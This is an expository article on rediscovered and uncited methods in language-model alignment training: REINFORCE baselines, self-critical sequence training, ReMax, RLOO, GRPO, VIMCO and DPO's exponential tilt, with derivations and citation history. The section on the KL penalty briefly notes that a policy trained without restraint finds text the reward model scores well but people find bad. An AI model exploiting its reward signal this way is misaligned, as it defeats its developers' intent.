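# Rediscovery and missed prior art in language model alignment research

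## What counts as rediscovery, and the methods the cases turn on

*A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) trains an image-captioning program by sampling several captions for each image and subtracting from each caption's score the average score of the others. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) does the same with several responses to each prompt to train language models on human preferences. Its formula for the subtracted term differs from Luo's only in notation.

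Rediscovery is the publication of a method or result that was already public, whether or not the later authors knew of it. The earlier public work is its prior art, a term from patent law. In alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, several methods for language models closely resemble or exactly match earlier published methods from reinforcement learning, machine translation, dialogue research and controllable text generation (making a model's text have a chosen property, such as a topic or sentiment). Judging these cases takes some mathematics, because the same method can appear under two names and in two notations. It also takes careful wording, because openly reviving an old method is quite different from repeating one without citing it.

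### Policies and reward models

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$, and $\theta$ for the model's adjustable numbers. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from scores for its own actions, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Alignment researchers also call a language model a policy.

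An action can be defined in different ways. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for this kind of training, treats each token as an action and each unfinished response as a new situation. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that this is unnecessary because the score arrives only when the response is complete, so they treat the entire response as a single action. Reinforcement learning researchers have long called this setting, in which a single choice receives a single payoff, a bandit problem. Luo's captioning formula also gives one score to each finished caption, which is a large part of why the two methods are so easy to match.

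The scores come from different sources. Luo used CIDEr, an automatic measure of caption quality. Nobody has a comparable formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns a scoring function from human judgements. Developers first train the model on example responses, typically human-written. People then compare pairs of responses and mark the one they prefer, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give the preferred response a higher score. Finally, developers train the first model, the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

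The link between numbers and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward of response $y$, the probability that a person prefers $y_+$ to $y_-$ is

$$P(y_+\succ y_-\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_+)}}{e^{r(x,y_+)}+e^{r(x,y_-)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_+)-r(x,y_-)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response about a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a difference of 2 gives it about 88%. Fitting the reward model means minimizing $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_+)-r(x,y_-))$ over the collected pairs. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, and the comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward. The Bradley-Terry model is named after the two statisticians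 who published it in 1952. It is a rediscovery too, because Ernst Zermelo had used the same formula to rank chess players in the 1920s.

### REINFORCE and the baseline

Training the policy means raising its expected reward. The difficulty is that a reward, whether from a metric or from a reward model, scores finished text, and the sampled words do not vary smoothly with $\theta$. One cannot simply differentiate through them. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, gets around this by differentiating the probabilities instead. Leaving out the prompt for brevity, and taking $R(y)$ as a fixed score:

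$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\sum_y R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

The middle step uses only the identity $\nabla\log\pi = \nabla\pi/\pi$. The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own outputs, so we can estimate it by sampling. Each update draws a response, scores it, and raises its log-probability in proportion to the score.

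The estimate is correct on average but often very noisy. Suppose a policy chooses between two responses with equal probability, and a single parameter $\theta$ shifts probability from the second to the first. The first earns a reward of 11 and the second a reward of 10. At even odds, $\nabla\log\pi$ is $+0.5$ for the first response and $-0.5$ for the second, so a single sample gives an estimate of either $+5.5$ or $-5$. The true gradient is their average, $0.25$. Updating on one sample at a time therefore moves $\theta$ back and forth in large steps, with only a small average movement in the right direction.

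A baseline $b$ is a number subtracted from the reward before the update. With $b=10.5$ the estimates in the example become $0.5\times0.5$ and $-0.5\times-0.5$, which is $0.25$ both times, and the noise is gone. That the average stays put is no accident of the numbers. For any $b$ that does not depend on the sampled response,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=b\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y)=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

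Subtracting a baseline does not change the expected gradient, because probabilities always sum to one and the gradient of their sum is therefore zero. A good baseline reduces the noise in the gradient estimate, though a bad one can increase it.

The argument requires $b$ not to depend on $y$. If the baseline contains the sampled response's own reward, $b$ varies with $y$ and can no longer move outside the sum. Luo states that $b$ must be independent of the sampled caption. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise explains that leaving a response's own reward out of its baseline keeps the gradient estimate exactly unbiased. Averaging the rewards of the *other* samples satisfies the condition because the samples are independent of one another, and it needs no additional model. PPO, by contrast, needs a critic, a separate network that learns to predict the reward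 still to come. Ahmadian and colleagues count up to four models in memory at once when PPO runs: the policy, the critic, the reward model and a frozen reference copy.

### The KL penalty

The reference copy is there because a reward model is only an approximation to what people want. A policy that trains against it without restraint finds text that scores well and reads badly, and Ahmadian and colleagues call the restraint crucial for this reason. The usual restraint is a charge for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning began:

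$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The constant $\beta$ sets the price. Because the penalty is itself an average over sampled responses, one can fold it into the reward and train on

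$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

A response that is twice as likely under the policy as under the reference model incurs a penalty of $\beta\log 2$, or about $0.69\beta$. $R$ now depends on $\theta$, while the REINFORCE derivation treated the reward as fixed. Differentiating the new part adds a term $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$, which is zero by the same identity that keeps the baseline from biasing the gradient.

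The policy that maximizes the penalized objective has an exact form called the exponential tilt, which is the reference model with each response reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. Direct preference optimization, a widely used training method from 2023, depends on this form.

### Multiple discovery and lost sources

Robert K. Merton, a sociologist of science, called repeated discoveries "multiples". In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that the history of science records thousands of them. Some are nearly simultaneous, and in others a scientist repeats a discovery made years earlier. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had already listed about 150 in 1922. Merton argued that discoveries become nearly inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are looking at the same problem. He added that this hypothesis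 had itself been repeatedly rediscovered, and named Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein among the people who had arrived at it.

Merton had put the claim more strongly in 1961. In a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he held that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples" and that a discovery made only once is the exception that needs explaining. The words "in principle" make this hard to refute. Merton's 1963 paper also gives a reason for caution. Historians know who solved a problem but seldom know how many others tried and failed, so discovery is inevitable only under conditions that nobody has properly identified.

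In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) searched more than 40 million journal articles for separate papers that displace the same earlier reference, which they take as a sign that the papers do the same job. Their results support Merton's core argument that breakthroughs grow out of their historical context, but not his statistical model. He treated repeated discoveries as random events following a Poisson distribution, whereas the data have a long tail. Displacing the same reference is weaker evidence than containing the same equation, but a method that works across 40 million papers cannot check the equations.

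If discoveries recur because conditions are ripe, conditions in alignment research look very ripe. The REINFORCE formula is over thirty years old, several fields share the problem of training a text generator on a score, and there are few obviously sensible baselines. Two groups could independently think of using the average score of the other samples as a baseline. Merton also sees value in repeated discoveries. In his account, a rediscovery happens when the first report gets lost in the literature and somebody has to repeat it, so multiple discoveries are "redundant, but not necessarily superfluous".

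Citations can also go missing because a result is too familiar. Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". A result becomes so much a part of accepted knowledge that people keep using it but stop citing its source. His foreword to Eugene Garfield's *Citation Indexing* (1979) describes how this happens. Writers who know where an idea came from assume their readers know too, and leave out the reference. Readers who don't know tend to credit whoever introduced them to the idea, so an "altogether innocent transmitter" can end up with the reputation of an originator. Merton adds in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988) that many such omissions don't really breach the duty to cite, because informed colleagues recognize the source anyway. A phrase like "the Bradley–Terry model" works as a citation even without a reference.

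This explanation fits some alignment cases better than others. The foreword reports an argument by Garfield and two co-authors that obliteration happens only after a work has been highly visible, a stage that a large share of publications never reach. Obliteration can explain why a paper uses REINFORCE without mentioning Williams. When a paper doesn't mention a short technical report little read outside its own field, unawareness is a more likely explanation.

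### Five kinds of case

- Uncited reuse is a rediscovery whose reference list omits the earlier work. The term describes a document and implies nothing about what its authors knew or intended.
- A credited revival brings an old method to a new setting and names its source.
- In an independent discovery the later authors reached the result on their own, without knowledge of the earlier work.
- Concurrent work appeared so close in time that neither group could be expected to know the other's.
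- Misplaced credit means citing a later paper as the source of a result that is older.

These kinds overlap. An independent discovery often looks exactly like uncited reuse, since people do not cite what they have never seen. Telling the two apart takes evidence about how the work came about, such as dated drafts, letters or the authors' own account, and for most papers no such evidence is public. "Uncited reuse" is then the most that anyone can responsibly say. Claiming more is a serious accusation. In the 1988 essay, Merton describes citation as what scientists owe one another for using their work, and failure to cite a text that one has drawn on is treated as theft. Such an accusation requires evidence that the later work drew on the earlier one, and a resemblance between two formulas is not enough.

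The opening pair is milder than it may have seemed, because both papers are credited revivals of the averaged baseline. Luo credits a 2016 paper by Andriy Mnih and Danilo Rezende, and Ahmadian and colleagues credit a 2019 paper by Kool and others. These sources are three years apart, so a reader who follows only the later one may get the wrong date for the idea. Later descriptions can blur the date further. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes the method as "a modern REINFORCE modification", although captioning researchers were already using it in 2020.

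Fame pulls credit in the same direction. Merton's name for this is the Matthew effect: well-known scientists receive more recognition than obscure ones for comparable work. One of his examples concerns two companion papers by the biologists Richard Lewontin and John Hubby, published back to back in 1966 with the order of the authors reversed. The paper with Lewontin's name first collected some 525 citations and the other about 310, and the two men put the gap down to Lewontin's being better known among the readers. (It also reported the results, while its companion described the method, so reputation may not be the whole story.)

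### Sorting a case

The first step is to check whether the equations match, which takes careful reading. Luo writes $\hat c$ for a caption and $I$ for an image where Ahmadian and colleagues write $y$ for a response and $x$ for a prompt. Substituting one set of letters for the other makes the baselines identical. The rewards they average differ, because the later reward comes from a model of human preferences and includes the KL penalty, so the match covers the baseline but not the complete training method. Misprints can also mislead. Ahmadian and colleagues print the Bradley–Terry loss with an extra logarithm around the difference in rewards, which is surely a slip. Read literally, this would be a different loss, and undefined whenever the reward model ranks a pair the wrong way round.

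The earlier work must also have been public. Its date is the day a reader could first have obtained it, which for a preprint may be a year or more before the conference version. Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished at his death, and other scientists later made them again. These are multiples in Merton's sense, but his notebooks were not prior art because no one could have cited them. The label "concurrent" also depends on dates, though convention determines how long a gap it can cover. Authors generally apply it to their own work. In February 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues used it for a 2023 paper by another group that also generated extra samples to reduce variance.

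A claim that a paper failed to cite earlier work requires checking every version of the paper, including the appendices. Authors revise preprints, sometimes because a reader pointed out the earlier work, so a reference missing from the first version may appear in a later one. Even a complete search proves only that the authors did not cite the work.

It also matters what a paper claims as new. If a paper uses an old formula as a tool and claims novelty for an experiment, the formula's age does not weaken that claim. Luo makes the modest claim that a simple change of baseline, taken from elsewhere, trains captioning models better with no extra overhead. Ahmadian and colleagues claim that most of PPO's machinery is unnecessary when the starting point is a pretrained language model.

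The remaining check is what the later paper adds, because a case that looks like repetition can be mostly extension. Earlier researchers had reported that REINFORCE was too noisy for language because there are so many possible outputs. Ahmadian and colleagues reply that those reports came from models that began training from random or weak starting points, whereas a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step. They tested this by varying how much bias PPO accepts in exchange for lower noise, and the setting with the least bias and the most noise earned the highest reward. A captioning paper from 2020 could not have shown this for the language models of 2024, whatever baseline it used.

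## Averaging sampled rewards, from image captioning to GRPO

A good baseline is close to the policy's expected reward on a given prompt. PPO trains a critic to predict this value. A simpler method is to sample a second answer to the same prompt and subtract its reward from the first answer's, which avoids training a second network. At least six papers between 2016 and 2024 used this method with very similar formulas, but only some of them cite one another.

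### The greedy output as baseline

A captioning program normally writes its final caption by greedy decoding, taking the most probable word at each step. REINFORCE needs random samples instead. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, put the two together. For each image they drew a random caption $y$, produced the greedy caption $\hat y$ as well, and scored both with CIDEr. The difference

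$$A(y)=R(y)-R(\hat y)$$

then multiplied $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$ in the update. Reinforcement learning researchers call a reward minus its baseline the advantage. Suppose the greedy caption scores 1.1 and the random one 0.9. REINFORCE without a baseline would make the random caption more likely, because 0.9 is positive. With the greedy baseline its advantage is −0.2, and the update makes it less likely.

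The greedy caption depends on $\theta$ but not on the sampled caption, so subtracting its score does not change the expected gradient. Rennie and colleagues give the proof. They wanted to avoid the alternatives of the time, a learned baseline or a full critic, because training several networks on one another's outputs can be unstable. The greedy baseline requires one extra pass through the model. It also ties training to the way people will use the program, since only captions that beat its current greedy output gain probability. On the evaluation server of MSCOCO, a standard captioning benchmark, the method raised the best CIDEr result from 104.9 to 114.7. Other researchers quickly adopted it, and in 2020 Luo listed uses in video captioning, summarization, reading comprehension and speech recognition.

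Seven years after the captioning paper, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *ReMax*, used the same difference to train language models. For each prompt, their pseudo-code generates one random and one greedy response, scores both with a reward model, and subtracts the greedy response's score from the random one's. The ReMax formula is the formula above with a prompt in place of the image and a reward model in place of CIDEr.

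In an early version of the preprint, Li and colleagues call this baseline a "new variance-reduction technique" and do not cite Rennie. The version they prepared for ICML, a leading machine learning conference, adds references to older work on machine translation and a 2016 paper by Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and others on training text generators with REINFORCE, but it still omits Rennie and describes the technique as "new". The abstract of *ReMax* (2024), which Li, Xu and colleagues published in the conference proceedings, also describes it as "new".

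The greedy baseline is therefore uncited reuse, though Li and colleagues are otherwise careful about credit. In an appendix they state that they were not the first to treat text generation as a reinforcement learning problem, and they trace the theory of baselines back to 1991. They also cite Ranzato and others, whose method Rennie's team set out to improve.

ReMax also makes contributions that no captioning paper could have made. Li and colleagues explain that language models in particular can be trained without a critic because sampling a response is fast, no outside randomness affects the text, and the only reward arrives at the end. For a model with 7 billion parameters, dropping the critic cut GPU memory use by about 46% and made training about 1.6 times as fast as PPO. They also measured how much rewards differ between prompts, and found scores from −14.25 to 7.25 in a single batch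 with Llama-2-7B. A request for a short story and a question about the capital of New Zealand receive quite different rewards whatever the quality of the answers, so a running average over all prompts is a poor baseline for either. ReMax instead uses the reward for the greedy response to each prompt as that prompt's baseline.

### The mean of the other samples

The reward of one greedy output is still only a rough estimate of the expected reward. Luo instead sampled $K$ captions per image and used the mean score of the other captions as the baseline for each one. The experiments gave both methods five samples per image, so that only the baseline differed. CIDEr rose on all four captioning architectures. The smallest gain was 0.8 points, on the oldest design, while a Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, gained 3 points (126.6 to 129.6). In five further pairs of runs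 on one architecture, the mean rose only from 127.3 to 127.9, but the score improved in every pair. The gradients were also less noisy throughout training, and the greedy caption was no longer needed.

Luo also tried replacing the greedy caption with a single random one, which is roughly the new method with $K=2$, and CIDEr fell from 122.7 to 122.1. One random score is too noisy an estimate of the expected reward, so averaging helps only with enough samples.

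Luo's paper cites the 2016 paper by Mnih and Rezende but not the 2019 paper by Kool and others, which Ahmadian and colleagues credit for the same estimator. It therefore revives the 2016 work with credit and rediscovers the 2019 work, though nothing in the text indicates the rediscovery.

Ahmadian and colleagues brought the estimator to RLHF under the name RLOO, for REINFORCE Leave-One-Out. They describe ReMax, a 2023 paper, as concurrent work, but prefer RLOO because it trains on every response and also uses each one in the baseline for the others. ReMax generates two responses per prompt but trains on only one, since the greedy response serves only as the baseline.

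Their experiments are the main addition. Across several models and two datasets, one for helpfulness and harmlessness and one for summarization, a basic policy gradient beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, which measures how often a judge prefers one model's response. RLOO did better than PPO and direct preference optimization on every pairing of model and dataset. These results do not obviously contradict Li and colleagues' finding that plain REINFORCE trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model badly, because the basic policy gradient in Ahmadian's comparison included a learned baseline.

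### GRPO

In February 2024, the same month as the RLOO preprint, the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Its researchers used the method to train DeepSeekMath, a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics. For each question the policy writes a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},\qquad \bar r=\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}r_j$$

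The top of the fraction is nearly the RLOO advantage. The only difference is that $\bar r$ includes the answer's own reward, while RLOO leaves it out. The other $G-1$ rewards add up to $G\bar r-r_i$, so

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}}=r_i-\frac{G\bar r-r_i}{G-1}=\frac{(G-1)r_i+r_i-G\bar r}{G-1}=\frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

A baseline that includes the sampled response's own reward fails the condition that guarantees an unbiased gradient. This does little harm here because, by the identity, using the full group mean shrinks every advantage by the same factor, $(G-1)/G$, so the expected update keeps its direction. DeepSeek used groups of 64, for which the shrinkage is under 2%, and a slightly higher learning rate would cancel it.

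Take four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0, 1. For a correct answer, the other three rewards average 1/3, which leaves an advantage of 2/3. The group mean is 1/2, which leaves 1/2, and 4/3 times 1/2 is indeed 2/3. The standard deviation of the four rewards is also 1/2, so GRPO's division turns the advantage into 1. (Some software computes the standard deviation with $G-1$ in the denominator, which gives about 0.87 instead.)

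| Update rule | Weight on a correct answer | Weight on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 1 | 0 |
| Greedy baseline, greedy answer correct | 0 | −1 |
| Greedy baseline, greedy answer wrong | 1 | 0 |
| Mean of the other samples (RLOO) | 2/3 | −2/3 |
| Mean of the whole group | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Group mean, then division by the standard deviation (GRPO) | 1 | −1 |

Dividing by the standard deviation is a real difference between GRPO and RLOO, because the divisor changes from question to question. If 32 of 64 answers are correct, each correct one gets a weight of 1 under GRPO and about 0.5 under RLOO. If only one is correct, its weight is about 7.9 under GRPO and 1 under RLOO. The division also removes the scale of the rewards, so multiplying every score from the reward model by ten makes RLOO's advantages ten times larger but leaves GRPO's unchanged.

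GRPO keeps PPO's method for reusing a batch of responses for several updates. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses, so both algorithms multiply each token's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and clip the gain from moving that ratio far from 1. GRPO also divides each response's contribution by the response's length. Later researchers found flaws in this and in the division by the standard deviation. GRPO puts the KL penalty directly into the loss, while RLOO subtracts it from the reward.

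Clipping had no effect in DeepSeek's main experiment because the researchers updated the policy only once after each round of sampling. At that point the old and new policies are identical, so every ratio is exactly 1. Without clipping, the method is REINFORCE with a group-mean baseline, rescaled by the standard deviation and the answer length, plus a KL term. Ahmadian and colleagues also found that clipping mattered little. In their PPO runs it affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and switching it off made no meaningful difference.

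*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists clipping and the handling of the KL penalty as the main practical differences between GRPO and RLOO. It adds that many programs for training reasoning models now omit the KL penalty, which makes the two methods even more similar.

GRPO's main contribution was evidence that this kind of baseline works for mathematical reasoning, rather than a new baseline. DeepSeek trained on about 144,000 questions. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder competition problems of MATH. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on a Chinese mathematics test, although the reinforcement learning data included no questions for that test. A variant that scored each step of a solution separately did better than scoring whole answers. Like ReMax, GRPO saves the memory a critic would use. GRPO as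 introduced in DeepSeekMath still used a trained reward model to score answers, although *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* describes it as a method that needs none. That description fits later work in which a program checks the answers.

The GRPO paper cites PPO, the method PPO uses to estimate advantages, and a blog post on estimating KL divergence. It does not cite Rennie, Mnih and Rezende, Kool, Ruotian Luo's captioning paper, or even Williams's 1992 paper on REINFORCE. It also does not cite ReMax, which had been public for months. The one Luo in the reference list is a different researcher, who worked on a mathematics model. RLOO appeared too late to cite. GRPO's group-mean baseline is uncited reuse. DeepSeek presented the method as a variant of PPO, and someone who starts from PPO and removes the critic may never encounter the captioning literature. This explanation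 for the omission is a guess that can't be confirmed from the reference list.

### Is VIMCO the nearest ancestor?

Luo also noticed the resemblance, with help from Google's chatbot Gemini. In a January 2026 blog post, Luo describes asking Gemini about related work while reviewing papers for a computer vision conference. Gemini replied that self-critical sequence training was being revived through GRPO. When asked about Luo's own 2020 paper, Gemini correctly described its baseline as mathematically identical to RLOO's.

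Luo then turned off web search, told Gemini that the GRPO paper seemed related to earlier papers it had not cited, and asked it to guess which ones. Gemini listed VIMCO, the method from Mnih and Rezende's 2016 paper, first, as "arguably the strongest mathematical predecessor", and self-critical sequence training second. Luo was astonished, because people rarely mention VIMCO. Luo had cited it in 2020 after hearing about it in a talk, but skimmed the paper again and could not tell from the equations how it related to GRPO.

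The connection does exist, but it takes a line of algebra to see. Mnih and Rezende were training models with hidden variables. Their method draws $K$ samples and gives them one shared score, the logarithm of an average:

$$\hat L=\log\Big(\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}f_i\Big)$$

Here $f_i$ is a positive number that measures how well sample $i$ accounts for the data. Sample $k$ has no reward of its own from which one could subtract a baseline. VIMCO therefore compares the shared score with the score that would have resulted if an average of the other samples, $\bar f_{-k}$, had stood in the place of $f_k$:

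$$A_k^{\text{VIMCO}}=\log\Big(\frac1K\sum_{i}f_i\Big)-\log\Big(\frac1K\Big[\bar f_{-k}+\sum_{i\neq k}f_i\Big]\Big)$$

Now remove both logarithms, so that the shared score is a plain average. Everything cancels except the terms for sample $k$:

$$\frac1K\big(f_k-\bar f_{-k}\big)$$

If $\bar f_{-k}$ is the ordinary mean, this is the RLOO advantage divided by $K$. Mnih and Rezende also allow a geometric mean, which gives a slightly different result. So VIMCO contains the leave-one-out idea, and Luo was right to credit it in 2020. A reader comparing the published formulas could easily miss the link, because one has a difference of two logarithms and the other has a reward divided by a standard deviation.

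Kool's estimator and Luo's are closer relatives of GRPO than VIMCO is. Both give each sample its own reward and have no logarithm, so GRPO's baseline differs from theirs only by the constant $G/(G-1)$. Gemini's answer without web search found VIMCO, which is a real ancestor, but mentioned neither of the closer two. It also supposed that DeepSeek had "likely cited REINFORCE", but the reference list shows this is wrong. Even so, chatbots may well be useful for finding lost sources.

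Luo also reports that RLOO cites self-critical sequence training and the 2019 paper, but not VIMCO. GRPO cites none of them, and Luo calls it "poor scholarship, rich engineering". The charge of poor scholarship is harder to support than the praise for the engineering, because the missing citations don't show what anyone at DeepSeek had read.

### Training only on correct answers

Some developers avoid reinforcement learning by sampling many answers, throwing away the wrong ones and fine-tuning the model on the rest. They need no critic and no baseline, and the procedure looks like ordinary supervised learning. The equation shows that it is REINFORCE all the same. Let $R_i$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

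$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}R_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)=\frac1G\sum_{i:\,y_i\ \text{correct}}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

The left side is the REINFORCE update without a baseline, and the right side is the update for supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers. This case is the first row of the table above. Wrong answers have a weight of zero, so they lose probability only because the correct ones gain it.

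The match is exact only while the answers come from the current policy. Developers often sample a large batch once and train on it for many steps, but the policy changes after the first step. DeepSeek's researchers compared fresh sampling with a fixed batch on a smaller model. The two performed about equally at first, but fresh sampling did clearly better later in training. GRPO did better than both. The researchers attributed this to its graded weights, which penalize bad answers and distinguish between good ones.

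The loop of generating, filtering and imitating is older than its use in language models. In 2017 Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber published expert iteration, which they tested on the board game Hex. A tree search guided by a neural network finds better moves than the network would choose alone. The network learns to imitate those moves and then guides the next search. This corresponds only loosely to REINFORCE, because the moves come from the search, not from sampling the network. The correspondence is much closer when repeated sampling and an answer check replace the search. A 2022 method called STaR did this for reasoning problems by fine-tuning a model on its own worked solutions that ended in the right answer, and the paper notes the similarity to a policy gradient.

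RAFT (Reward rAnked FineTuning), which Dong and others introduced in 2023, applies the loop to human preferences. The policy writes $k$ responses, a reward model ranks them, and the policy trains on the best one. Ahmadian and colleagues point out that combining rewards with a supervised loss already had a name, "bandit-to-supervised conversion", and that researchers had used it successfully on language tasks in 2018. In their tests, RLOO outperformed RAFT and was more robust to noisy rewards. They note that RLOO learns from all the responses, including those RAFT discards.

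RAFT differs slightly from REINFORCE with 0/1 rewards, because whether a response counts as a success depends on the other responses it is compared with. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, analyze such differences for questions whose answers are either right or wrong. Each algorithm samples answers, gives each a weight and makes a supervised update with those weights. Davis and Recht show that training maximizes the average, over questions, of an increasing function of $p$, the probability that the policy answers a given question correctly, and that the choice of weights determines which function.

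REINFORCE maximizes $p$ itself, with or without a valid baseline. Averaging over the correct answers only, and skipping the question when there are none, maximizes something close to $\log p$. RAFT does nearly the same when rewards are 0 or 1 and ties are broken at random, since picking one correct answer gives the same update on average as averaging over all of them. (It differs when every answer is wrong, because RAFT then trains on a wrong one.)

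For GRPO the function is close to $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. With a large group, the standard deviation of 0/1 rewards is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and dividing the ordinary gradient by it gives

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\,p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\,\big)$$

This gives some questions more influence than others. Compared with REINFORCE, GRPO multiplies the gradient by 2 for a question that the policy gets right half the time, and by about 10 for one that it gets right either 1% or 99% of the time. Maximizing $\log p$ instead multiplies the gradient by $1/p$, which is 100 at 1% and roughly 1 at 99%.

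Subtracting a baseline reduces noise without changing the objective. People usually justify dividing by the standard deviation in the same way, but it does change the objective, and this is the clearest mathematical difference between GRPO and the captioning methods. It is less clear whether the change is an improvement. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to $p$ itself, and note that a model flexible enough to answer every question correctly would maximize all of them at once. With several questions and a limited model, the functions can favour different compromises, and Davis and Recht expect the best choice to vary by task.

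They call their general procedure "Algorithm 1" and refused to invent a "cutesy, impenetrable four letter acronym". Self-critical sequence training is usually abbreviated to SCST, which has four letters, as do RLOO, GRPO, RAFT and STaR.

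## Direct preference optimization and the older formula it rests on

Sampling methods such as RLOO and GRPO improve a policy gradually. When their objective includes a KL penalty, a short calculation gives the policy that maximizes the objective, called the exponential tilt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the formula for this policy to train a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The formula is much older than DPO. The DPO paper credits earlier work for it, but some later papers credit DPO.

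### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt $x$, the task is to choose the distribution $\pi$ over responses that maximizes

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The tilt is the distribution

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

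where the normalizing constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives an identity that returns several times below:

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\beta\log Z(x)$$

The right-hand side does not contain $y$. Under the best policy, every response therefore has the same reward once the penalty is taken off. Using the identity to replace $r$ in the objective leaves

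$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so the tilt $\pi^*$ is the unique maximizer, and the maximum value of the objective is $\beta\log Z(x)$.

Suppose there are only two possible responses, with rewards 1 and 0, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and $\beta=1$. Their weights are $0.5e\approx1.36$ and $0.5$, which sum to $Z\approx1.86$. Dividing by the sum gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. This policy earns an average reward of 0.73 and incurs a penalty of 0.11, for a total of 0.62, which is $\log Z$. Leaving the reference model unchanged scores 0.50. Always giving the better response earns the full reward of 1 but incurs a penalty of $\log 2$, for a total of 0.31.

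A weaker penalty moves the policy further from the reference model. With $\beta=0.1$ the better response gets more than 99.99% of the probability, and with $\beta=10$ it gets about 52%. The result also depends on the reference model's probabilities. If the reference model gave the better response a probability of only 0.1, the tilt with $\beta=1$ would raise it to 0.23, and the worse response would still be more likely.

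Generating text directly from the formula is impractical because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ responses of just ten tokens. RLHF therefore trains a policy to approximate the tilted distribution.

### From control theory to language models

In statistical physics, the same calculation produces the Boltzmann distribution, with energy in place of negative reward, temperature in place of $\beta$, and a uniform reference distribution. The formula's history therefore starts before control theory.

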